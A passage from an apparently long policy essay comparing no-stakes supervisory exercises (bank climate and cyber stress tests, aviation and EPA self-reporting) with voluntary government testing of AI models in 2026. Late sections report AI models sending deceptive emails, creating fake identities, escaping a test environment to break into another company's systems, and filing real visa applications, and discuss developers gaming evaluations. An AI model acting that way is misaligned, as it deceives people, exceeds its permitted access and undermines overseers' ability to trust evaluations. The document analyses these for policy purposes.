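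What firms did for the CBES is more informative than how they rated it, and suggests that they took it seriously. Some held rehearsals before it began, based on what they expected the Bank to ask. About three-quarters added their own or purchased data to the Bank's figures on physical risk, and just over half did so for the risks of moving to a low-carbon economy. Respondents described training credit officers, building new models and contacting large numbers of clients.

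It is less clear that the CBES was the reason. British supervisors had set out what they expected of firms on climate risk in 2019, and some respondents attributed changes at their firms to other commitments, such as public reporting. Still, only 8 per cent said that climate stress tests had been a routine part of risk management before the CBES, while more than half afterwards called them an integral part of it. Only about 20 per cent called them an integral part of business strategy. About the same share disagreed that the CBES results themselves had been directly useful to their firm.

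Many interviewees thought the results for physical risk looked unrealistically low. They blamed the scenarios, which left out effects such as broken supply chains and mass migration. The Bank blamed firms' models, and both explanations are probably right.

### Climate tests in the euro area and the United States

The ECB's climate test included 104 banks, according to Sustainable Investor's *ECB climate stress tests find bank practices lacking*. Each bank had to complete a long questionnaire and provide the emissions and revenues of its 15 largest corporate borrowers in each of 22 polluting industries, or up to 330 companies. The ECB asked only the 41 more advanced banks to project losses.

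The ECB's *2022 climate risk stress test* (2022) reports that supervisors challenged banks' submissions in three cycles between March and June, and in selected cases made banks change their inputs, do further analysis or provide evidence. Unlike in a regular stress test, supervisors did not replace any of the banks' figures with their own. The 41 banks projected combined losses of about €70 billion across three short-term scenarios. The ECB thought this significantly understated the risk, partly because the scenarios included no recession and covered only about a third of the banks' exposures, and partly because the banks' models were still rudimentary.

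This test compares firms better than the CBES does, because the ECB had given every bank the future price of carbon and the growth of each industry. About a tenth of the banks that projected losses, or roughly four, still ignored climate factors and used only ordinary economic variables. Another tenth allowed for both the direct and indirect effects of a higher carbon price, and used actual data on their large borrowers. Low effort probably explains part of the weakest banks' result. They may not have known how to put a carbon price into a credit model, but the ECB had chosen their group for being relatively advanced.

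The ECB made a similar argument about the industry as a whole. In every area it assessed, at least some banks had overcome the difficulties, so it concluded that the others could do better.

Banks in the test also reported different emissions for the same companies, partly because they had bought data from suppliers whose figures differed. Two banks could therefore have worked equally hard and still given very different answers. This may explain some of the tenfold differences in the CBES.

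The ECB acknowledged that banks had made considerable efforts to supply data. In its press release *Banks must sharpen their focus on climate risk* (2022), it credited them with "comprehensive and innovative information" but found that most still lacked robust methods and relevant data. AFME (2022), a trade body for banks and other financial firms, welcomed the test as a learning exercise and stressed that climate data were still at an early stage. That explanation suits its members because it attributes the weaknesses to something outside their control, but it does not explain why some banks left out the carbon price.

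The Federal Reserve's pilot with six banks adds little evidence about how hard firms tried. The Fed reported in its 2024 summary that the banks lacked consistent data on buildings, insurance cover and their borrowers' plans, and that in many cases they had turned to outside suppliers. The gaps in Europe were much the same. Because the summary covers so few banks and gives no individual results, outsiders cannot tell whether a bank with poor results had made an effort.

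### A test with the loss fixed in advance

Climate risk was new to most of these firms. Banks had more practice at the task in the ECB's 2026 geopolitical test, because their yearly assessments of their own capital already had to include a reverse stress test. According to the ECB's *Geopolitical risk reverse stress test of euro area banks* (2026), the new test replaced that one, which limited the extra burden. Each bank had to devise a geopolitical crisis that would reduce its capital ratio by at least three percentage points, and explain how the damage would happen and how it would respond.

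The ECB fixed the loss in advance, so banks did not have the usual reason to understate it, which is to look safer. The ECB also ruled out any change to Pillar 2 guidance, though poor work could still affect a bank's binding capital requirement through the Supervisory Review and Evaluation Process (SREP). The test was therefore close to what the third view proposes, except that the penalty was vague.

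The ECB (2026) reported in its July results that banks had shown they could design scenarios suited to their own risks. Most submissions translated the imagined crisis into losses sensibly. About a quarter of the banks based their scenario partly on a Middle East conflict that closed the Strait of Hormuz, while others chose an escalation of the war in Ukraine or tension over Taiwan. Around 20 per cent set themselves a larger loss than the ECB required. They had nothing obvious to gain from this, although some may have been reusing a harsher test they had already prepared.

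A minority of banks did noticeably less. The ECB called some banks' approach "rather rudimentary". Several projected no meaningful strain on their access to cash, despite assuming a large loss of capital. Some listed the steps they would take in the crisis without estimating how much these would help. A bank needs no outside data to make that estimate and has to plan for such situations anyway, so low effort is a more plausible explanation here than it was for climate risk.

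Some banks were still too optimistic about how they would recover, assuming, for example, that they could raise capital or sell loans at good prices in the middle of the crisis. Forty per cent of the banks planned to sell portfolios or other assets, which would be difficult if they all tried at once. This optimism may have been sincere. It probably often was in the CBES, where few firms at first explained how they would cope if their competitors were doing the same thing.

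### What firms admitted

Firms in these exercises admitted a good deal, some of it useful. In the CBES, banks acknowledged gaps in how they had modelled the No Additional Action scenario. Bank of England staff used these admissions to correct the figures, and found that corporate loan losses could be 40 per cent higher than the banks had submitted. Cedar Bank's warning about its old valuations would also be valuable, because a supervisor can use a poor estimate if the firm explains what is wrong with it.

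Banks gave less comfortable answers to the ECB's climate questionnaire. About 59 per cent (61 of 104) said their stress tests did not include climate risk, although the ECB had already told banks with material climate risks that it expected them to consider including it. Most banks with a climate stress test had a process for validating it, but three-quarters of those left the validation to the department that had built the test. More than 30 per cent of all the banks said the pandemic had made this work less of a priority, which is close to admitting low effort.

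It is hard to know how much of this candour came from the promise about capital. A bank that falsely claimed to have a climate stress test would have had to describe it in the rest of the questionnaire, so lying would have been risky whatever the stakes. The results also fed into the SREP, so the banks were admitting shortcomings that could still count against them.

Most of the admissions were also fairly safe to make. Firms conceded that they lacked data, relied on suppliers or had not finished building their models, and most of their competitors conceded the same. The candour claim would have stronger support if a bank had volunteered a weakness of its own that the supervisor did not suspect, such as a large loan that no other bank would have made. Some banks may have done so, but the Bank of England and the ECB kept individual submissions confidential, so outsiders cannot tell.

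The ECB could use its cyber test to measure how far banks exaggerate when their capital is not directly at stake, by comparing banks' answers to the questionnaire with the performance of the 28 that also had to restore systems from backups. In the scenario, an attack had disrupted the bank's daily business, and the bank had to activate its emergency plans and restore normal operations. A bank that claimed it could recover within a day and then took four would have overstated its abilities, deliberately or not. The ECB published only general conclusions, among them that banks should be able to meet their own recovery targets and estimate their losses adequately, which suggests that some could not.

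## Whether firms believe that nothing will follow

Both claims assume that firms believe the supervisor's promise of no consequences. A firm that expects its answers to harm it later will behave partly as if the exercise had consequences. It can judge how likely such harm is by looking at what supervisors did with the results of earlier exercises.

### What became of the results

The Bank of England's guidance for the CBES ruled out capital requirements and said that the Bank would not tie a firm's projected losses "directly" to actions the firm had to take, which left room for indirect consequences. When the Bank published the results in May 2022, it said it would give each firm feedback and use the findings to direct the firm's efforts to improve. It also planned to share the main lessons with the government and foreign regulators, partly to advance their thinking about whether capital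 requirements should cover climate risk.

None of this broke the promise, and firms could have foreseen most of it. According to Insurance Journal (2021), the Bank's governor, Andrew Bailey, said at the launch that the exercise would lead to more robust management of climate risks across the sector.

The ECB's climate test had more tangible consequences. When it launched the test in January 2022, the ECB ruled out a direct effect on capital through Pillar 2 guidance, but warned that the results could affect banks' binding requirements indirectly, through their SREP scores. That July, in its slides on the results, it said there would be no direct effect on the guidance "this year". Insurance Journal reported in 2023 that the ECB said the test had contributed to its decision to raise several banks' minimum capital.

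The ECB had therefore done what it said it might do, but several banks had to hold more capital partly because of a test it had presented as a learning exercise. Other banks had a reason to work harder next time if the ECB was penalising careless work, but a reason to admit less if it was penalising banks for what they had admitted. The results fed into the SREP only qualitatively, so the ECB was probably responding to how banks managed climate risk, which it had learned about largely from their own answers.

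Banks heard a similar promise before the 2024 cyber test. According to Insurance Journal, ECB officials told executives on a call that even bad results would not automatically raise capital requirements, but did not rule out an indirect effect. The ECB later used those results in the SREP too. Without seeing the submissions, outsiders can't tell whether the earlier increases had made banks more guarded.

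### The ratchet effect

A frank bank has reason to fear what economists call the ratchet effect. In the Soviet Union, a factory manager who beat one year's production target could expect a higher one the next year, so managers learned to produce less than they could. The same effect can arise in supervision without anyone breaking a promise.

Suppose Ash Bank and Birch Bank take part in an exercise without consequences. Each knows that it would lose £900 million on its office loans. Ash reports that figure, but Birch reports £500 million.

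1. The supervisor leaves both banks' capital requirements alone, as it promised.
2. A year later it writes its first capital rule for office loans. The best evidence it has is in the banks' submissions.
3. It makes each bank hold enough capital to cover the loss it reported, so Ash needs £400 million more than Birch. At an extra cost of 8 per cent a year, Ash pays £32 million a year for its candour.
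4. The supervisor announces another exercise, on a different risk. Ash's managers remember the last one and send in the lower figure.

A bank that saw this coming would have held back the first time.

A supervisor's good intentions don't solve the problem. By the second year the supervisor has strong evidence that Ash's loans are risky, and ignoring it would be reckless towards Ash's depositors. The more a supervisor cares about safety, the harder it will find it not to act on a frank submission.

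The ratchet is much weaker if the supervisor uses the results only to write a common rule. Suppose it sets the same requirement for 18 similar banks, equal to the average loss they report. If Ash reports an extra £400 million of losses, the requirement rises by about £22 million for Ash and each of its competitors. A bank has more to fear from individual requirements like those in the SREP.

### How much doubt a promise can survive

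A bank does not have to be certain of a promise to act on it. In the earlier example of the bank with faulty backups, revealing the problem cost £3 million with the supervisor's promise and £10 million without it. The expected cost of hiding it was £4.6 million with the promise and £6 million without it. If the bank thinks the promise will fail with probability *b*, it does better to reveal the problem when

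3 + 7*b* ≤ 4.6 + 1.4*b*

which is true as long as *b* is below about 29 per cent. A supervisor with a fairly good record could therefore still get an honest answer from this bank.

Doubt also affects how hard firms work. In the illustration with 400 firms, removing the stakes left only 40 firms doing the work, but all ten that found a weakness reported it. Now suppose each firm thinks there is a one-in-four chance that the supervisor will later bring back the original charges: 8 for a firm that has not proved itself strong, and 10 for one that has admitted a weakness. An answer is then worth

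0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 2.5

so *e* rises from 0.1 to 0.25, and 100 firms do the work. But a firm that finds a weakness now expects to pay 2.5 for admitting it and only 2 for keeping quiet. All 25 such firms keep quiet, and the supervisor hears of no weaknesses at all. The expected penalty has raised effort and lowered candour, much as an immediate one would.

Effort rises here only because firms expect the later charges to fall on any firm that cannot prove it is strong. If they expected the supervisor to penalise firms that admit weaknesses and leave silent firms alone, they would have no extra reason to examine themselves and would still keep quiet.

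Something like this may have happened in the CBES. Participants did a lot of work, and most of what they admitted was safe to admit. Firms that expected climate rules to follow and wanted to be ready for them would have behaved this way. But the pattern is weak evidence of distrust, because firms that fully believed the promise of no consequences and had few secrets would have done the same.

### How pilots came to report their mistakes

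American aviation faced the same distrust in the 1970s. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood how low their clearance allowed them to fly. Six weeks earlier a crew from another airline had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly missed the ground. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached the crew that crashed.

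In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, invited pilots and air traffic controllers to report such incidents and offered them limited immunity from punishment. Many were reluctant because the FAA also wrote the rules and could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which does aviation research but has no power over pilots, to collect and analyse the reports. NASA began doing so in April 1976.

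A pilot who files a report puts their name and contact details on a separate strip, which NASA's analysts can use to telephone for more detail. The analysts then send the strip back to the pilot as proof of filing, and remove identifying details from the report before the FAA or anyone else can read it.

The immunity applies only if the pilot files within ten days and the violation was accidental. It does not cover crimes, accidents or a lack of competence, and a pilot does not qualify if the FAA has found them in violation of its rules in the previous five years. The FAA waives only the fine or suspension, so even a pilot who qualifies can have the violation put on their record. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached.

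NASA received about 400 reports a month in the scheme's early days and has now received more than two million. Pilots evidently trust the arrangement, though air traffic has also grown and airlines now forward many reports from their own programmes. It is harder to say how much the reports have improved safety. *Coming Clean...and Cleaning Up?* (Toffel and Short, 2007) quotes a 2004 American government audit that found the FAA and NASA had no formal national programme for measuring effectiveness. Because people choose what to report, the number of reports about a hazard does not show how common it is.

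Pilots report mistakes partly because the FAA still punishes those who don't, so aviation doesn't prove, as is often thought, that people speak freely once nobody will punish them. A pilot who has strayed from the assigned altitude doesn't know whether the FAA noticed. Filing a report takes a few minutes and protects the pilot from suspension if the FAA did notice. If the FAA stopped suspending licences altogether, this immunity would be worthless, and pilots would report only out of concern for safety.

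The aviation record also has little bearing on the claim about effort, because pilots report what they have just seen, whereas a bank that wants to report its exposure to flooding may need months to work it out.

### American factories that report themselves

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) offers companies a similar bargain, and researchers have measured its effects more closely. An earlier case involving the brewer Coors shows why companies might want such a bargain. Coors reviewed its own emissions, found that it had been releasing illegal amounts of ethanol, and disclosed this. Colorado's health department then sought more than $1 million in fines, although it would never have known of the violations without the company's review.

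Under the EPA's Audit Policy of 1995, a company that finds a violation, reports it promptly and corrects it can avoid punitive fines. *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford, 2007) lists the conditions. The company must report the violation within 21 days and normally correct it within 60. The policy excludes violations reported after the EPA has announced an inspection, violations that did serious harm, and violations repeated within three years. The company must still pay back whatever it saved by breaking the rule, so that it cannot profit from breaking it deliberately and then confessing.

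The policy also rewards companies for looking for violations. A company that finds one through a systematic audit can have the whole punitive fine waived, while a company that finds one by chance gets a 75 per cent reduction. This is close to the third view's idea of attaching consequences to the quality of the work.

Toffel and Short report that nearly 3,500 facilities disclosed violations under the policy between 1997 and 2003. In *Coerced Confessions* (2008), Short and Toffel used comprehensive data on the programme and found that a facility was more likely to disclose if the authorities had recently inspected it, had taken enforcement action against it, or had singled it out for closer scrutiny. Stafford, who studied hazardous waste, also found that frequently inspected facilities disclosed more.

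In one study, by contrast, inspections and enforcement did not seem to increase disclosure. *Corporate self policing and the environment* (Stretesky, 2006) compared 551 companies that had disclosed a violation with a random sample of 551 that had not used the policy but had been caught breaking environmental law. The choice of comparison group may explain the result. Regulators often catch violators by inspecting them, so the second group had probably been inspected more than ordinary companies, which would hide any increase in disclosure that inspections caused. On balance, the evidence favours a link between disclosure and inspections or enforcement, though regulators may also inspect the kinds of facility that have more to disclose.

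This complicates the case for removing stakes. The EPA removed a penalty for companies that confessed and kept it for those that didn't, and companies seem to have confessed mostly when they feared getting caught. In the terms used earlier, the policy lowered *R*, the penalty for revealing a weakness, but it worked best where *q*, the chance of discovery, was high. For the new risks that exploratory exercises cover, *q* is usually low. A bank in such an exercise may believe that nothing will follow and still see no reason to reveal a weakness.

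The comparison is limited because a factory that reports a violation admits breaking the law, whereas a bank with poor flood data has usually broken no rule. The bank therefore risks less by admitting the weakness, and a weaker threat may be enough to make it do so.

### What happened to those who confessed

Stafford found that facilities which reported themselves were less likely to be inspected later, whereas the ratchet effect would lead us to expect more attention from inspectors. Toffel and Short (2008), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found the same among facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, and called it an "inspection holiday".

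The EPA had never promised this. It told companies that self-audits would not replace inspections, but one of its administrators told the researchers that the agency had to avoid seeming to pick on companies that took part. A regulator can apparently build trust by treating frank firms well, even without a formal guarantee.

The two studies differ on which facilities benefited from disclosing. Stafford found that those with poor records gained more than those with good ones, while Toffel and Short found strong evidence of the holiday only for those with clean records. The studies covered different laws, and inspectors may have interpreted disclosures differently under each.

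Toffel and Short also tested whether the confessions predicted later behaviour. Among facilities with clean records, those that disclosed later had fewer of the abnormal events, such as breakdowns, that release toxic pollution. Facilities with poor records showed no improvement. Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, found that facilities with poor compliance records were less likely to follow through on a commitment to police themselves. Facilities were more likely to follow through under heavy surveillance, but also when they had committed without an explicit threat of sanctions, so a threat may lead firms to confess without making them much more diligent afterwards.

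Rewarding disclosure with fewer inspections gives firms a new way to game the system. Stafford cites an analysis of cases under the policy from 1994 to 1999, which found that more than 90 per cent of the disclosed violations concerned reporting and record-keeping. This may be because missing paperwork is easy to find and cheap to correct, but some companies may also have confessed to trivial violations to keep inspectors away from serious ones. A bank supervisor who measures candour by counting admissions could be misled in the same way.

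### Ways to make a promise hold

A supervisor can make its promise that nothing will follow more believable by giving up the means to break it. How much it loses depends on the method it uses.

Sending the submissions to an independent body, as the FAA did, gives firms the strongest protection against the supervisor. This suits aviation because a report about a confusing chart is useful to every airline, whoever wrote it. A bank's weakness is often specific to that bank, and the supervisor has to know which bank has it before it can require a fix. An independent body would be more useful for learning about a new risk, because it could question each bank, as NASA's analysts question pilots, and give the supervisor only the general lessons. Firms would also have to believe that the body was independent, which is easier with a separate agency than with a testing centre such as CAISI, which is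 inside a government department.

Anonymity is easier to arrange but gives firms weaker protection. Publishing results only in aggregate, as the Bank of England did with the CBES, protects a firm from investors and journalists, but the supervisor still sees each firm's results. The supervisor could accept submissions without names, but then it couldn't ask a firm to explain a strange figure, and firms could submit careless work with less risk. Removing names may also hide little when there are few participants. Only one of the seven lenders in the CBES was a building society, so any submission that mentioned the lender's members would have identified it.

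Legal protection works best against outsiders. American law lets a bank give its supervisor a privileged document, such as a lawyer's advice, without losing the right to withhold it from people who sue the bank. This makes it safer to share existing documents, but doesn't stop the supervisor from using them. A binding rule can restrict that use. Under an FAA rule, for example, the agency can't use a report made to NASA to take enforcement action, unless the report concerns an accident or a crime. Such a rule is harder to abandon than a promise in a speech or guidance notes, because the regulator would have to change it in public.

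Legal protection can also go too far. In the 1990s many American states passed laws that kept companies' environmental audits confidential or gave companies immunity for violations they disclosed. The economists Guerrero and Innes compared toxic pollution across states and industries from 1989 to 2003. They found that confidentiality and limited immunity tended to reduce pollution, because they encouraged companies to audit themselves. Sweeping immunity increased it, because companies had less reason to prevent violations. A bank that could admit any weakness without penalty might likewise take less care to prevent weaknesses. One exploratory exercise is unlikely to have much of this effect, but a permanent amnesty could.

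A promise with an expiry date burdens the supervisor least. Supervisors' promises often have an expiry date already, but a vague one. If a supervisor promises that results will have no effect on capital "this year", a firm has to guess about the next. If the supervisor instead promised not to use a submission against the firm for five years, the firm would know how long it had to fix any problem the submission revealed. For Ash Bank, whose office loans might all be repaid within five years, such a promise would be almost as good as a permanent one. It would be much less useful to a bank worried about flood damage to its mortgages over 30 years.

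A date can also mark when leniency ends and inspections begin. Toffel and Short report that the EPA wrote to small steel mills, urging them to disclose violations before the agency and the states stepped up inspections. The mills had a reason to look for violations, because inspectors were coming, and a reason to disclose them, because they would be treated more leniently if they did so first. A bank supervisor could make the same offer on backups, which it already knows how to test. It could not yet do so credibly for 30-year climate losses, because the banks know that its inspectors would have no reliable figure to check the banks' estimates against.

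## What hangs on a voluntary government evaluation of an AI model

In a bank exercise, the firm estimates its own losses and the supervisor checks the work. When a government evaluates an AI model, government staff usually run the tests, but the developer controls much of what they need to get an answer.

### From access to feedback

An evaluation starts with an agreement, because neither CAISI nor UK AISI can order a developer to submit a model or block a release. The developer then gives testers access to the model, often before its public release. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by NIST, the standards institute that houses CAISI. Safeguards are the training and filters that make a public model refuse to help with, for example, a cyberattack. Testers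 want them removed to see what the model could do for someone who bypassed them.

The testers have the model attempt tasks such as finding and exploiting flaws in software. Staff from other agencies may join, and some of the work can take place in classified facilities. Afterwards the testers give the developer private feedback, and the developer decides what to change. Sometimes the testers also publish their findings.

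The developer shows effort by providing access, time, staff and documentation, and candour by telling the testers what it already knows, such as the results of its own tests or a way round the safeguards that it has not yet fixed.

Suppose a developer's engineers have built tools that let their model complete 60 out of 100 hacking tasks. Government testers have the model for a week, use simpler tools, and get it to complete 35. If the developer doesn't tell them about its tools, the testers will probably underestimate the model. They would also get 35 from a developer that had never built such tools and didn't know its model could do better. The first developer is like Birch Bank, which hid its answer, and the second is like Cedar Bank, which never worked one out.

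The testers are still better placed than a bank supervisor who receives a figure of £500 million. They have seen the model complete 35 tasks, so they know it can do at least that much, whatever the developer tells them. They can't easily show that it could not do more, so the developer's candour matters most for abilities and faults that the testers would not find by themselves. How many they would miss depends on their skill and on how long they have the model.

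Time may be the most expensive thing a developer gives the testers. If a finished model would bring in an extra $5 million a day, holding it back for 30 days of testing would cost $150 million. A developer could tell the testers everything it knew and still allow them only five days.

### Two years of American arrangements

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release, for testing and joint research. The developers did not need its approval to release a model.

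In May 2026 CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST added that CAISI had renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the Commerce Secretary's directions and the administration's AI Action Plan. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The announcement lists the aims as information-sharing, voluntary product improvements and a clear understanding in government of what AI can do. It mentions no power to delay a release and contains no promise that other agencies will refrain from acting on what they learn.

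In June 2026 President Trump ordered officials to create a framework for reviewing the most capable models, though submitting a model remained voluntary. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that the order let the director of the National Security Agency decide which models were "covered" and allowed the government to classify the benchmarks behind that decision.

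Leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, agreed to the resulting framework at a White House meeting on 4 August. The administration did not plan to publish it, so the details come from unnamed sources and press reports. According to Nolan, a developer can hand over a model for up to 30 days before release, and a mix of administration officials, rather than a single agency, reviews it. The framework reportedly applies to closed models, which outsiders cannot download, if they are state of the art and pose national security risks. One person familiar with the briefing said that nobody had clearly defined either condition.

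Two of the reported terms make taking part more burdensome. Officials asked for models as close to launch as possible, when a developer has the least time to fix a fault and the most to lose from a delay. The developer's employees would also have limited access to the model during the review, a serious loss for a company that uses its newest model in its research.

The White House accord followed on 29 September. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the six signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, describe commitments to set up strong internal controls, have an independent external auditor assess them, and form a board committee to consider the auditors' reports. These commitments concern how a company runs itself, and none requires it to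 give a model to government testers. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that the White House announced no way to enforce it.

None of these arrangements is entirely free of consequences. The Bank of England could have raised capital requirements after the CBES but promised not to. CAISI can't impose a comparable penalty, which is in one way more reassuring than a promise it could break. But CAISI's lack of power doesn't restrain the rest of the government, and evaluators from other agencies may have been present.

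### The models Britain had to wait for

In September 2026 UK AISI, a British government body, lost early access to two American developers' new models, apparently because the US government requested it.

On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) cites a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies not to share the models with UK AISI until American authorities had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior American official defended it, saying "they're American companies" and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model.

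On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed its decision, so American developers could again give Britain early access without upsetting Washington. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) described the reversal as a sign of a softer line on international safety work.

Anyone who judged effort only by which models UK AISI had received before launch would have rated both developers poorly. According to Politico, that would have been a mistake, because their own government had asked them to wait. The episode also weakens the argument that silence is bad news. If a developer can have a diplomatic reason for staying away, one with something to hide can stay away too and look much the same.

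It also shows that taking part can have consequences for a firm, whatever the result. A developer that ignored the request would have risked its standing with the White House before any British test began. Banks rarely face this choice, because their supervisors can usually compel them to take part and don't normally ask them to avoid other supervisors' exercises.

### What a developer can still lose

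The most obvious risk to a developer is bad publicity. In August 2026 UK AISI disclosed that models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during its July cybersecurity tests. Nolan reports that Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for two. The actions included creating fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sending deceptive emails. UK AISI had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off key safety filters. It responded by building new network controls. Many readers probably remembered only the names of the models. A developer that supplies a version without safeguards is trusting the testers to contain it, and to explain the circumstances if they fail.

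Lawsuits give developers another reason for caution. In July OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Duball, OpenAI now faces a class action over the incident, and Anthropic warned investors in the prospectus for its share offering of "significant and unpredictable legal claims". A claimant's lawyers would want to see a private CAISI report that had warned of a fault three months before it caused harm. Pringle (2026), in *If AI is going to destroy humanity*, reports Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's position that the government will not shield AI companies from liability.

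American law also penalises some kinds of concealment, since it is a crime to knowingly make a materially false statement to a federal agency, even in a voluntary test. A developer's position therefore partly resembles that of the bank with the faulty backups, which faced a penalty only for hiding its weakness. But prosecutors would find it much harder to act against a developer that did not mention something nobody had asked about.

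Firms may also have government contracts at stake, though this is more speculative. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. NIST says that evaluators from across government regularly give feedback through a task force of national security experts that CAISI convenes. A department that buys models and also hears how they performed would find it hard to disregard a bad result when it next chose a supplier, even if nobody had intended the test to inform purchases.

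A good result could also help a developer win customers. Smaller developers and developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, told Nolan they feared the August framework would push customers towards closed models that looked "government-approved". Some were unsure whether they could submit their models at all. If customers do come to treat a review as a seal of approval, then even if there are no penalties, developers will have a reason to prepare for the test in ways that improve the result without making the model safer. For instance, a developer might train its model on tasks like the ones the testers use to check its safeguards.

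A developer that waits 30 days for a review also risks letting a competitor launch first. Some competitors would not have to decide whether to wait, because the framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models.

### Binding laws and bills

Alongside these voluntary arrangements, some laws impose duties on developers, mostly to publish their safety plans and report incidents. California's law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and gives large developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident. In Europe, developers can sign a code of practice to show they are complying with the EU's AI Act. Signatories report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on severity, with updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the problem (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

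These laws don't penalise a developer for a poor score in a CAISI evaluation. But if a test uncovers or causes an event serious enough to count as an incident, the developer may have to report it to an authority that can impose fines. Based on Polinsky and Shavell's model, this could make the developer reluctant to be evaluated.

So far the laws seem to cover less than their wording suggests. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that Californian officials judged the Hugging Face incident to fall below the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the European authorities, but the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* also cites assessments that American state laws may be poorly equipped for such events. A worrying test score is unlikely to meet California's threshold if a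 break-in at another company did not.

Future laws may matter more to a developer deciding how frank to be. The September accord itself suggested that turning its steps into law might make sense. Earlier that month, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups wrote to Senate leaders asking for mandatory, independent audits of AI models. The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (Moran, 2026) would require certain developers to send incident reports to the Commerce Secretary, whose department includes CAISI. The same department would then receive both these compulsory reports and the models that developers volunteer for evaluation.

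Mandatory testing would not necessarily raise the stakes of a result by much. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) examined a proposed framework that would have required a CAISI evaluation before release. CAISI could not have blocked a release, and a developer could have gone ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute concluded that the requirement would bind only as far as CAISI's capacity allowed. Whether a firm must take part is a separate choice from what happens to it afterwards. The ECB's climate test, for example, was mandatory for banks but did not directly change their capital.

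An admission can also quickly bring a developer new demands, much as in the ratchet effect. On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted visa applications through the department's public website. Hoefer (2026) recounts in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that the model was supposed to fill in a practice form, and found the real one when the practice version failed to load. It filed 20 incomplete applications, and the department processed none of them.

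The next day the Super Intelligence Force, Trump's new AI task force, declared that reporting such incidents was a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. The task force specified no penalties, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. The following week its leaders warned developers that late notification and inadequate repairs would "not be tolerated", according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Yet the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first formal meeting. This left developers unsure whether the duty was legally binding and what would happen if they ignored it or complied.

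### Who receives the results

The stakes also depend on whom the testers answer to. By the autumn of 2026, CAISI had a new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and its position was unsettled. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) cited a report in The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. The Commerce Secretary had reportedly invited both men to help manage CAISI six months earlier.

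ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story from November, adds that the administration had asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office. The story relies on two anonymous former officials. It also reports that the administration hired a director in April and dismissed that person within days. The next director resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute became acting director. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of UK AISI's budget. It had also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

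Critics told the Associated Press that political officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others thought a position closer to the president could bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. A developer risks little by submitting a weak model if officials mute bad results, but if they take a close interest, a bad result could reach people who influence government purchases, new rules and how the government treats the company generally.

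Cairncross's office reportedly asked developers to keep their models from British testers. He also helps run the working group on the September accord, Stan reports, and would oversee some of CAISI's senior staff. A developer might reasonably assume that anything it told CAISI in confidence could come up in discussions of other matters. A company on good terms with the White House might hardly worry about this, but one that had recently criticised its policies might hand over the model and volunteer very little information.

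The end of publication spares developers public embarrassment, but it also prevents outsiders from seeing whether a developer cooperated, so a careful developer gets no credit for its work. This makes CAISI a little more like the Bank of England in the CBES, except that the Bank published a summary and made an explicit promise about how it would use the results, and CAISI has done neither.

The administration may yet offer developers something closer to such a promise. On 12 November the task force discussed ways for operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and energy companies, to report cyberattacks and vulnerabilities without fear of legal consequences. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* (2026) mentions this protection only for those operators. For AI developers, it describes progress on national standards for reporting safety incidents.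 *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, on the news blog of the software company Emergent, says the task force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months for AI companies that report critical incidents. Reuters' account does not support that, so it is doubtful that developers have any such protection. Even if they do, it would cover reports of incidents, not weaknesses that government testers find in a model, and it would not stop a private claimant from suing.

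## How candid and careful AI developers have been

Nobody has tested the same AI developer with and without consequences, so the evidence on how consequences affect candour and care is indirect. It consists of how much access and help developers gave outside testers, which flaws they volunteered, and whether they accepted the publication of bad results.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic handed over in 2025

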